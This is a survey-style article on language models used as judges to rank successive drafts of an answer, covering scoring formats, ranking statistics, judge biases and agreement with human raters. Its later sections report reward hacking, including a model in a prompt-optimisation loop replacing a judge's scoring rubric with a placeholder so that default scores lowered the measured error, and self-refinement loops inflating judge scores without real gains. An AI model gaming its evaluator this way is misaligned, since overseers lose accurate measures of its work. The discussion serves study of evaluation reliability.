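# Language models as judges of refined answers: their biases and their agreement with human preferences

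## How language models rank successive versions of an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to other text, called a prompt. Its first reply is often not the best it can produce, so since about 2023 developers have had models criticise and rewrite their own answers, sometimes several times. Someone then has to choose among the versions. People are slow and expensive, so developers commonly send the versions to a language model with a prompt asking which is best. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge".

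Language models that act as judges also compare chatbots and grade test answers. Ranking drafts of the same answer is harder than most judging tasks because the drafts tend to be close in quality, so a small bias in the judge can determine which draft ranks higher.

### The refinement loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop a form that researchers still run as a baseline:

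1. The model receives the question and writes an answer, version 0 (R0 for short).
2. The same model receives the question and R0, with an instruction to criticise the answer.
3. The model receives the question, R0 and the criticism, and writes version 1 (R1).
4. Criticism and rewriting repeat until a stop condition holds. This is either a fixed number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or a signal in the criticism that nothing is left to fix.

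A refinement round consists of one criticism and one rewrite. In an example from Madaan and colleagues, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to n. The first version, R0, adds them one at a time. The model criticizes this as slow and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, which the next version, R1, uses. The prompt for the criticism contains worked examples, chosen so that the model will name a concrete change and point to the phrase that needs it. From the second round on, the rewriting prompt also includes every earlier version and criticism, to keep the model from repeating a mistake. The method requires no training, and the same model writes, criticizes and rewrites the answer. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, with the models of that time.

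*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs its version of *Self-Refine* for up to ten rounds and uses deliberately generic criticism prompts, since hints about the task can inflate the results. Such hints can introduce external feedback, which is information from outside the writing model, such as test results, a checklist of faults or an expert's comments. A loop that relies on the model's own opinion lacks this information.

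The basic loop returns its last version without comparing it with earlier ones. Madaan and colleagues found that when a model rewrote an invented acronym, it could improve one quality and worsen another, so they had the model produce numerical scores to help pick the output. This made the model a rudimentary judge. Judge-filtered refinement puts the judge inside the loop, so that a revision replaces the current version only if the judge prefers it.

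### Three ways to put the question

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's question, one or more answers, the criteria for judging and sometimes a reference answer, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026). The judge returns a verdict, with or without an explanation. Judging is pointwise, pairwise or listwise depending on the number of answers in the prompt.

In pointwise judging, the model scores one answer at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as an expert evaluator and requires it to give its reasoning before rating the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The method is simple and takes little compute, but it is coarse, because several good drafts can easily all get an 8. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that such scores may miss subtle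 differences and are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

In a pairwise prompt, the judge sees two answers, labelled A and B, and names the better one or declares a tie. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) recommends this format when the differences are slight and hard to quantify, as they are between most successive drafts.

In listwise judging, the model receives three or more answers in one prompt and ranks them from best to worst. Benchmarks often use a shorter version of this task. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, evaluates judges by giving them four answers at once and asking only for the best.

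The formats differ greatly in how many model calls they require. Six versions, R0 to R5, make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Since a judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first, careful users run every pair in both orders, for a total of 30 calls.

| Format | Answers in one prompt | Calls for N versions | Calls for six versions | Answers the judge reads in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | N | 6 | 6 |
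| Pairwise, one order | 2 | N(N−1)/2 | 15 | 30 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 2 | N(N−1) | 30 | 60 |
| Listwise | N | 1 | 1 | 6 |

*Rehearse* (2026), which uses a judge to rank ideas for machine-learning experiments before they are run, also makes two calls per pair, or 20 calls for five candidates. Judging each pair twice requires a rule for when the two verdicts conflict. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both positions, and otherwise called the pair a tie. They also described an approach that needs fewer calls, assigning positions at random so that the effect of order averages out over many comparisons. Random assignment does not correct a single comparison, which is often all that a refinement loop has.

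A loop can save calls by comparing each new version only with the current one. Six versions then require five pairs and ten calls, but R5 is never compared directly with R0. The loop can also skip the ranking and take the last version. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark in which judges criticise answers and then rank the rewrites, notes that this may be more practical because the number of pairs grows quadratically.

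Listwise judging needs only one call, but it gives the judge more positions to favor. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of that year's judges changed their choice more than half the time when three or four answers were reordered in the prompt. Chance explains part of this, since a judge choosing at random would also repeat its choice less often with four answers than with two.

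Individual scores and pairwise comparisons are not safely interchangeable. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet prefer the second when it sees them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which the judge prefers R1 to R0, R2 to R1, and R0 to R2.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of pairwise verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a version wins. If a judge prefers R1 to R0 on 130 of 200 questions, R1 has a win rate of 65% against R0. Ties commonly count as half a win for each side. With more than two versions, the overall win rate depends on which versions were compared, and a version compared only with weak ones looks stronger than it is.

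The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for the opposition. It gives each version i a strength s_i and supposes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Equal strengths give each version a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the stronger version 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Logistic regression fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so one strength can be set to zero. For a refinement loop, the natural choice is R0, the first draft, so that every other strength measures progress since then.

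Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the Bradley–Terry curve on another scale. One unit of s is about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. But a running Elo system adjusts the two ratings after every contest, so the final numbers depend on the order of the contests. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing model answers to questions on scientific literature, gives this as a reason for fitting Bradley–Terry to all the comparisons at once. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry for its website, where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry strengths to some 1.8 million of these votes but reports them on the Elo scale, and recent papers that refer to Elo ratings have often done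 something similar.

The model has three weaknesses that matter for small sets of drafts. A version that wins every comparison has no finite strength, because the fit keeps improving as its estimated strength grows. This happens easily when each version has only a handful of verdicts. The model also hides circular preferences. If R1 beats R0, R2 beats R1 and R0 beats R2 equally often, all three get the same strength, as though the judge had no preferences. Finally, the basic formula doesn't allow for ties. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension that gives ties their own probability.

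The Borda count is the usual way to combine full rankings from several judges. It gives each version points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. With three versions, a first place might earn 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1. If three judges return the rankings (R2, R1, R0), (R1, R2, R0) and (R2, R0, R1), then R2 gets 8 points, R1 gets 6 and R0 gets 4.

| Version | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
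|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| R1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| R0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

R2 wins with 8 points. Each judge's ranking implies three pairwise verdicts, and the number each version wins can be calculated from its total. A version ranked last by every judge would still earn 3 points, so subtracting 3 from each total gives the pairwise wins, which are 5, 3 and 1 out of a possible 6.

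*Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) uses this count inside a refinement loop. In each pass, three judges rank the current version, a revision, and a synthesis of the two. The labels and order are shuffled, and the judges have no record of how the versions were produced. A tie goes to the current version, and the loop stops when the current version has been kept for two passes in a row. Including the critic and the two writers, a pass takes about six calls. Circular preferences were rare, at 1.1% over 91 passes, so a single ranking distorted the judges' verdicts only slightly.

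Adding a near-copy of a candidate can change the winner under Borda, a flaw that especially affects refinement. If three of five judges prefer R1 to R2 and the other two prefer R2 to R1, R1 wins. But if the candidates also include R3, a slightly worse copy of R2 that every judge ranks just below it, R1 gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 points and R2 gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. R2 now wins, although no judge's ranking of R1 relative to R2 has changed.

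### Bias as a response to an irrelevant change

Researchers usually test a judge for bias by changing something that has no bearing on quality, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes. A preference for the longer of two drafts is not enough to show bias, because the longer draft may be better. Ye and colleagues built a test suite called CALM that checks for twelve kinds of bias this way. The change can be to the answers, such as swapping their order or padding one with words that add nothing, or to the instructions, such as telling the judge that an answer is a revision.

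The measure is the robustness rate. For N comparisons, let y_i be the judge's verdict on comparison i and ŷ_i its verdict after the change:

$$\text{robustness rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the verdicts match and 0 when they don't, so the rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. When the change swaps the answers' positions, the verdicts match if the same answer wins in both orders. The change must be irrelevant to quality for the rate to be a fair test of the judge. If the padding makes an answer harder to read, the judge is right to mark it down.

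Language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge can also change its verdict when nothing has changed at all. The consistency rate measures this. Let y′_i be the verdict when the identical prompt goes to the judge a second time:

$$\text{consistency rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(y_i = y'_i)$$

The robustness rate is close to meaningless unless it is compared with how often the judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated. A judge that tossed a coin would have no bias, yet it would score about 0.5 for robustness to any change. Ye and colleagues reported both figures for two OpenAI models that are now of historical interest only. GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped and 85.6% when the prompt was simply repeated, so most of its instability was noise. The older ChatGPT kept 56.6% after a swap and 90.6% after repetition,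 so most of its instability came from the order of the answers.

The check is still needed for judges that reason at length before answering. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that single pairwise verdicts from these judges are still noisy, and they propose drawing several verdicts on each pair and combining the counts.

### Reliability, validity and the two standards

A judge is reliable to the extent that it returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and valid to the extent that its ranking reflects what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly reliable, with a consistency rate of 1 and verdicts unaffected by the order of the answers, but its rankings might still be useless.

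Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped 65.0% of the time, and 77.5% of the time with a few worked examples in its prompt. They left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". *Reels-RSI* (2026), a system that rewrites the code behind short explainer videos, asks a judge whether the new videos are better than the old. The judge chose the new video 48 times out of 48 when it came second and 14 times out of 24 when it came first. Repeating the comparison only with the new video second would have shown perfect agreement, but that agreement would have mostly reflected the judge's bias toward the second position.

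Testing a judge's validity requires an outside standard, either human preference or checkable correctness. For human preference, people compare the same versions as the judge, and the agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which judge and human choose the same answer. Correctness can be checked by testing whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right result. Chiang and colleagues divide the common benchmarks the same way, placing school mathematics problems and multiple-choice examinations under correctness and their own voting site under preference.

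An answer can meet the standard of human preference without being correct, since a fluent wrong answer may well please a reader who cannot check it. Such an answer can also mislead a language model acting as judge. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. Current models are far better at mathematics, but an answer can still improve by one standard and not by the other. Essays and advice usually contain nothing that can be checked for correctness, which leaves human preference as the only standard.

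Researchers disagree about what such rankings are good for. Some hold that a strong model judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and so can substitute for them. Others hold that judges' scores rise from round to round while the answers get no better. A more modest position is that a judge that measures quality poorly may still be useful for filtering out revisions that make an answer worse.

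## The case that model judges can stand in for human raters

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a model can stand in for a human rater if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, at a lower cost. Zheng and colleagues made this argument in June 2023. They regarded human evaluation as the gold standard but thought a model could approximate it, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot has therefore already learned a good deal about what raters like.

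### The 2023 agreement study

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that range from role play to mathematics. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three weaker open models answered the questions. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities.

The raters worked from almost the same instructions as GPT-4 and did not know which models had written the answers. They could skip up to five questions, and they could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions. Each received $20 for judging at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call them experts, which is fair compared with ordinary crowd workers, but the raters received random questions regardless of their field.

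The table gives the agreement rate between GPT-4 and a randomly chosen rater, and between two randomly chosen raters.

| Comparison | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First answers, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Follow-ups, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Follow-ups, ties dropped | 85% | 82% | 50% |

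In every row, GPT-4 agreed with human raters at a rate within a few points of the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, and usually above it. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% agreement comes from the rows that exclude ties. With ties included, GPT-4 disagreed with a rater about a third of the time, and two raters disagreed with each other about as often.

Dropping ties removes the hard cases. On first answers, it excludes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a rater, those in which at least one of them called a tie. The published percentages imply that the two agreed on only about a third of these. GPT-4's verdicts also count as ties if they changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% agreement figure excludes its least stable verdicts.

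Excluding ties raises agreement even more for weaker judges. Zheng and colleagues ran a second test on about 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64% of the time and Claude-v1 only 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%. Claude-v1 nearly caught up because excluding ties removed more than half of its comparisons.

Agreement also depended on how much the two models being compared differed in strength. When they had similar win rates, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on about 70% of the votes that were not ties. When one model was far stronger, they agreed on nearly all of them. The 85% is therefore an average over easy and hard pairs, and many of the pairs were easy because three of the six models were weak.

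Matching the agreement between two people is also an easier standard than it sounds. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement among the raters is 1/3. A judge that votes A, with the majority, agrees with two of the three raters, so its agreement is 2/3. Zheng and colleagues gave this example and calculated how often a judge that always voted with the majority would agree with individual raters. On first answers, it would agree 90% of the time without ties and 81% with ties, compared with 85% and 66% for GPT-4. The majority judge's figures are inflated because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority, but they suggest that GPT-4 had more room to improve than the comparison with a single second rater implies.

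Whenever a rater disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. The result may also show that a fluent explanation is persuasive, because the raters never saw an equally fluent argument for the other answer.

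### Current judges differ widely in skill

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the case for replacing human raters now depends heavily on which model is the judge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, tested 21 newer models on pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same document, but one has a flaw planted in a single turn. There are seven kinds of flaw, including contradicting an earlier statement, inventing an answer that the document does not support, and forgetting an instruction from the start of the conversation. In the other conversation, the assistant faces a similar situation and responds well, so a judge cannot find the flaw just by looking for the awkward question.

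A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the kind of flaw, so lucky guesses are rare. A language model wrote all the conversations, and automatic checks discarded many of them. The researchers labelled a random sample of 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with wrong or ambiguous labels, concentrated among the pairs that were hardest for judges. They dropped those 17 and the hardest 5% of the remainder, which left 652 pairs in machine learning, biomedicine and finance.

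Tang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model that treats each judgment as a match between a judge and a conversation pair, which the judge wins by giving the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 Elo points and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. Under the fitted model, if gpt-oss-20b had an even chance of getting a pair right, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have a 99.9% chance.

Good judging has become cheap, however. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, reached 1695 points at $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. MT-Bench's raters earned $1 per question in 2023, or 50 cents for each of the two votes required. That is about 200 times Gemma's cost per comparison, though the ratio is only rough because the tasks differ.

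Models that wrote well did not always judge well. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues rewrote its prompt four times, adding decision rules, requests for step-by-step reasoning and hints about the kinds of flaw, but no version made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or its own predecessor, Opus 4.6. They advise changing the judge before spending time on the prompt.

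Two models also ranked higher as judges when they had generated the conversations themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 generate them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The same effect could arise in a refinement loop where one model both writes and judges.

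These results support the case for model judges only indirectly, because they test the judges against planted flaws rather than human preferences. They show that the best judges of spring 2026 could find and explain the kind of fault a careful reader would mark down. But two drafts of an essay may contain no such fault, in which case the judge has to weigh differences of degree.

### A judge's ranking against 1,500 expert comparisons

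In July 2026, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues) compared a judge directly with experts. In its benchmark, HypoArena, a model gets the facts of a case with the conclusions removed and must propose hypotheses worth investigating. The facts might come from a company's quarterly accounts or the background to a biology paper. A case can have several good answers, so there is no answer key.

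The researchers recruited two or three experts in each of three fields, all senior doctoral candidates or working professionals. The experts made 1,500 pairwise comparisons without knowing which model had written each answer. The work is slow because a case runs to about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) and each answer to about 1,000. The model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, evaluated the same pairs. The researchers then ranked 16 models twice, once by the experts' verdicts and once by the judge's.

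They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of models and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so a reader can calculate from each published value how many pairs the two rankings order differently.

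| Field | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.97 | 2 of 120 |
| Social science | 0.85 | 9 of 120 |
| Biomedicine | 0.53 | 28 of 120 |

With all three fields combined, tau between the judge's ranking and the experts' was 0.90. In finance, the judge could have replaced the experts with almost no effect on the ranking. In biomedicine, it agreed with them on the top four models but not on some lower ones. It ranked Qwen 3.6 Plus fifteenth, where the experts had it sixth, and GPT-5.4 Mini fifth, where they had it twelfth.

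It is not clear why biomedicine was so different. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to "interdisciplinary noise" in their main text, but say in an appendix that their analysis does not isolate the cause. Small samples are probably part of it. The win rates from the experts' votes in biomedicine are all fractions with small denominators, such as 10/11, 4/7 and 1/17, which suggests that each model was ranked on only a dozen or so comparisons with a clear winner. Most models in finance seem to have had about thirty or more. Seven of the 16 models in biomedicine had win rates between 37% and 58%, so a vote or two could have moved any of them several places. If so, the low figure partly reflects an unreliable human ranking and is weaker evidence against the judge than it appears.

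Zhong and colleagues also reran the benchmark with a second judge, MiMo v2 Pro. The two judges agreed on only 63% to 68% of individual comparisons, depending on the field, but their final rankings were nearly the same. Changing the judge moved a model by an average of 1.2 places out of 16. Each model's place depends on hundreds of verdicts, so errors in single verdicts largely cancel. This helps when comparing two models or two refinement methods, but not when a loop accepts or rejects a revision on a single verdict.

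Most of the evidence that model judges can stand in for human raters also comes from pairwise judging. When Seed 2.0 Pro scored answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, at least 95% of its scores in the scientific fields were 4 or higher. Tang and colleagues found that their ranking of judges changed noticeably when the judges scored conversations one at a time.

### Co-Scientist's tournament

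The most prominent system that ranks repeatedly improved answers by a judge's tournament is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a paper they revised in 2026, describe a group of agents, each of them a Gemini 2.0 model with its own prompts. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A scientist states a research goal. One agent writes the first hypotheses and another reviews them, with the help of web searches.
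2. Each hypothesis that survives review enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200.
3. The ranking agent chooses the matches. It tends to pair hypotheses that resemble each other, and it gives priority to new hypotheses and to those near the top.
4. For the top-ranked hypotheses, the agent simulates a scientific debate of several turns and then names a winner. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single-turn comparison, which takes less computing.
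5. Another agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders, by combining them, simplifying them or repairing their weak points. The originals stay in the tournament, and a new version rises only by winning matches.
6. A further agent summarizes the recurring criticisms from the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts.

The debate appears to be worth the extra computation when the choice is difficult. Gottweis and colleagues tested it on pairs of ideas in which exactly one was correct. With the older of two Gemini models, a plain comparison did as well as a debate on random pairs. On pairs of highly rated ideas, the debate did better with both models. It also nearly removed the judge's preference for the second idea in a pair.

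Gottweis and colleagues then tested whether answers with higher Elo ratings are better. They gave Co-Scientist each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a research goal. They sorted the answers into bands of 50 Elo points and calculated the share of correct answers in each band. Because the upper bands might have contained easier questions, they also had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times to give a baseline for each band. Accuracy rose with Elo, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is real evidence that the ratings are valid, but the test measured correctness on questions with one right answer, which open research goals don't have.

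In the best-known result, the ratings of hypotheses rose with computing time. Gottweis and colleagues took 203 research goals and divided Co-Scientist's hypotheses for each into ten groups, from the earliest tenth of the run to the latest. The best rating in a group and the average of its top ten both rose steadily from earlier groups to later ones, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually overtook those of several other models and the experts' best guesses. The ratings rose further when the system started from the experts' guesses.

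All of these ratings come from the system's own judge. A rising Elo means that the judge preferred later hypotheses to earlier ones, and Gottweis and colleagues say the rating is not based on independent ground truth. The agents that write the hypotheses also receive a summary of the criticisms made in the debates, so some of the rise could come from the agents tailoring hypotheses to the judge's preferences.

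Experts compared Co-Scientist with three other models on 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which system had produced each answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference of 0.14 is well within chance. Co-Scientist also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Four language models made the same comparison on all 15 goals, and each also preferred Co-Scientist. Gottweis and colleagues describe the human and model preferences as consistent, but warn that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

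Specialists in cancer and blood diseases also rated 78 of the system's proposals for reusing existing drugs highly, after a colleague had screened out the implausible ones. Oncologists then chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukemia, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. These results suggest that the top-ranked ideas were good. Neither test included low-ranked ideas for comparison, so the results provide little evidence about whether the ranking was right. Nobody asked the experts to compare an early hypothesis with a later one.

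### Do the figures carry over to successive drafts?

Nearly all of this evidence, including the agreement rates measured by Zheng and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, comes from answers by different models. Such answers can differ in knowledge, style and length all at once, while successive drafts by one model often share most of their text. The closest agreement figure in the MT-Bench study is the 70% for models of similar strength, but it excludes ties, which are likely to be common between drafts. GPT-4's 65% consistency after a change of order came from pairs of answers by one model, which are more like successive drafts.

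Co-Scientist directly compares refined answers with original ones. On 134 GPQA questions, its judge ranked a refined answer above all the others. These refined answers were correct 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best unrefined answers to the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for this 4.5-point gain runs from −2 to 11, so refinement may not have improved accuracy. In a second test, on hypotheses from recent biology papers, refinement raised an automatic quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10, and the interval for that gain only just excludes zero.

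A defender of model judges can reply that 70% agreement is enough if one asks enough questions. Suppose people prefer R1 to R0 on 60% of questions, and a judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever version they prefer. The judge will then prefer R1 on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions. It still picks the right version overall, but it understates the improvement. Distinguishing 54% from an even split takes about 600 questions, which is affordable at a fraction of a cent per comparison.

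The reply holds only if errors are equally likely in either direction. If every disagreement favored the revision, a judge with the same 70% agreement would prefer R1 on 90% of questions. If people had no preference between the two versions, that judge would still prefer R1 on 80%.

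## The case that judge scores rise without real improvement

A judge's scores can rise steadily without any real improvement if its errors all favor the revision, and a refinement loop makes this more likely. A score reflects partly the quality of the answer and partly the judge's errors, such as a preference for confident phrasing. When nobody wrote the answers with the judge in mind, these errors should help each answer about equally. In a loop, the writing model revises its answer to satisfy the judge's criticism. A change that exploits one of the judge's errors raises the score just as a real improvement does, and it is often easier to make.

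*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment, and concludes that such loops optimize toward the evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out. In an early prototype, a model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The model replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the change. The error fell because 3 was closer to the reference average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s.

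Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when optimizing for a score raises it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The risk should be greatest when the same model writes and judges the answers, since it will tend to make the changes that it overrates as a judge.

### A rising score at constant quality

The Bradley–Terry model shows how large the effect could become. Suppose that all versions of an answer are equally good, so people choosing between any two would split evenly. Each round adds a trait that is worth 0.4 units of strength to the judge, perhaps a more assured tone. Version k then has strength 0.4k in the judge's ranking, and the gaps in strength give these win rates:

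| Rounds between the versions | Gap in strength | Judge's win rate for the later version | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 77% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 88% | 50% |

A 60% win rate over the previous version looks like a modest, believable gain. Repeated at each version, it grows to 88% against the original by version 5, a lead of about 347 Elo points. Repeating the prompts or swapping the order of the answers would not reveal a problem, and adding questions would only make the 88% estimate more precise.

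By the same arithmetic, judge scores can rise while real quality falls. If each rewrite also lowers real quality by 0.1, the judge's score still rises by 0.3 per round. The judge then prefers version 5 to version 0 on 82% of questions, while people would prefer version 5 on only 38%.

The example assumes that the trait raises the judge's score as much in the fifth round as in the first. That is probably an overestimate, because there is a limit to how assured a tone can become. Measuring what happens in practice requires collecting human ratings of every version and comparing them with the judge's.

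### Essays that improved only for the judge in the loop

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) did this with 23 personal essays from college applications, all written before LLM chatbots. One model was both author and judge. The judge gave written feedback and used a rubric to score the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality. The author then rewrote the essay. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

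The researchers also varied how much of the dialogue each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. They ran 23 essays in each setting with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 92 trajectories per model.

An online judge, an offline judge and human raters scored every essay. The online judge had the earlier drafts in its prompt, and its feedback guided the rewriting. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it scored one essay at a time, without the dialogue, and had no influence on later drafts. The human raters were 23 freelancers, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities. Three of them rated each essay, and none saw two essays from the same trajectory.

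With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores. On the rewrites, the online judge's scores climbed far above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge stayed close to the humans throughout.

This last result matters most for anyone ranking versions. The offline judge was the same model, so it had the same preferences in essays. If the rewrites had worked by exploiting those preferences, its scores should have risen too. Most of the inflation therefore seems to have come from the judging conditions rather than the text. This fits poorly with Pan and colleagues' explanation that sharing a model drives the essays toward text that author and judge both misjudge. Their explanation could still hold if the model misjudges the text only when the dialogue is in its prompt.

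One of their sample trajectories shows how scores may rise without real improvement. GPT-3.5 asked for deeper reflection in an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. Its second rewrite reworded the first paragraph and added two general sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite was identical to the second, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and details from 9 to 7, so the scores were also quite noisy.

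A judge that gives credit for following its own advice would explain the jump in depth but not the results on shared context. The gap between the online judge and the humans was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and wider with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history cannot be the whole cause, since the gap appeared even when both roles saw only one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared dialogue blurs the two roles. With only 23 essays per setting, though, a real gap in the mismatched settings could easily fail to reach significance.

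GPT-4 inflated its scores less. Human scores lagged behind the online judge's in the middle rounds but rose toward the end, so the two moved in the same direction. Pan and colleagues took this as a hint that stronger models are less prone to the problem.

The results also depended on the rubric item. On conventions, GPT-3.5's scores and the human scores both rose through all five rounds, but on depth, details and style, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in later rounds. Grammar and punctuation have fairly settled rules, so model and human judgments of improvement are likely to match there.

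Later work confirms that other text in the prompt can change a rating. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, including GPT-5, tended to rate the same work more favorably in the conversation that had produced it than in a new one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a random low score to the prompt and presented it as the result of an earlier evaluation. Seven of eight models then lowered their ratings of unchanged texts. Earlier scores in a refinement loop are usually lower than the current one, so this kind of anchoring would slow the rise that Pan and colleagues observed and could not have caused it.

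A fresh call to the same model, without the dialogue, is an easy remedy for this kind of inflation. It would not help in the Bradley–Terry example, where the trait that misleads the judge is in the answer itself.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own answers as refinement continues. For answer i, let θ_i be its true quality and θ̂_i the score that the model gives it. The self-bias is the average difference over n answers:

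$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

A positive value means that the model overrates itself. A bias of zero can still hide a lopsided pattern, such as many small overestimates and a few large underestimates. The researchers therefore also computed the distance skewness of the individual errors x_i, which measures how unevenly they lie around zero. Take every ordered pair of errors, including each error paired with itself. Let D be the total of |x_i − x_j| over these pairs, and S the total of |x_i + x_j|. Then

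$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

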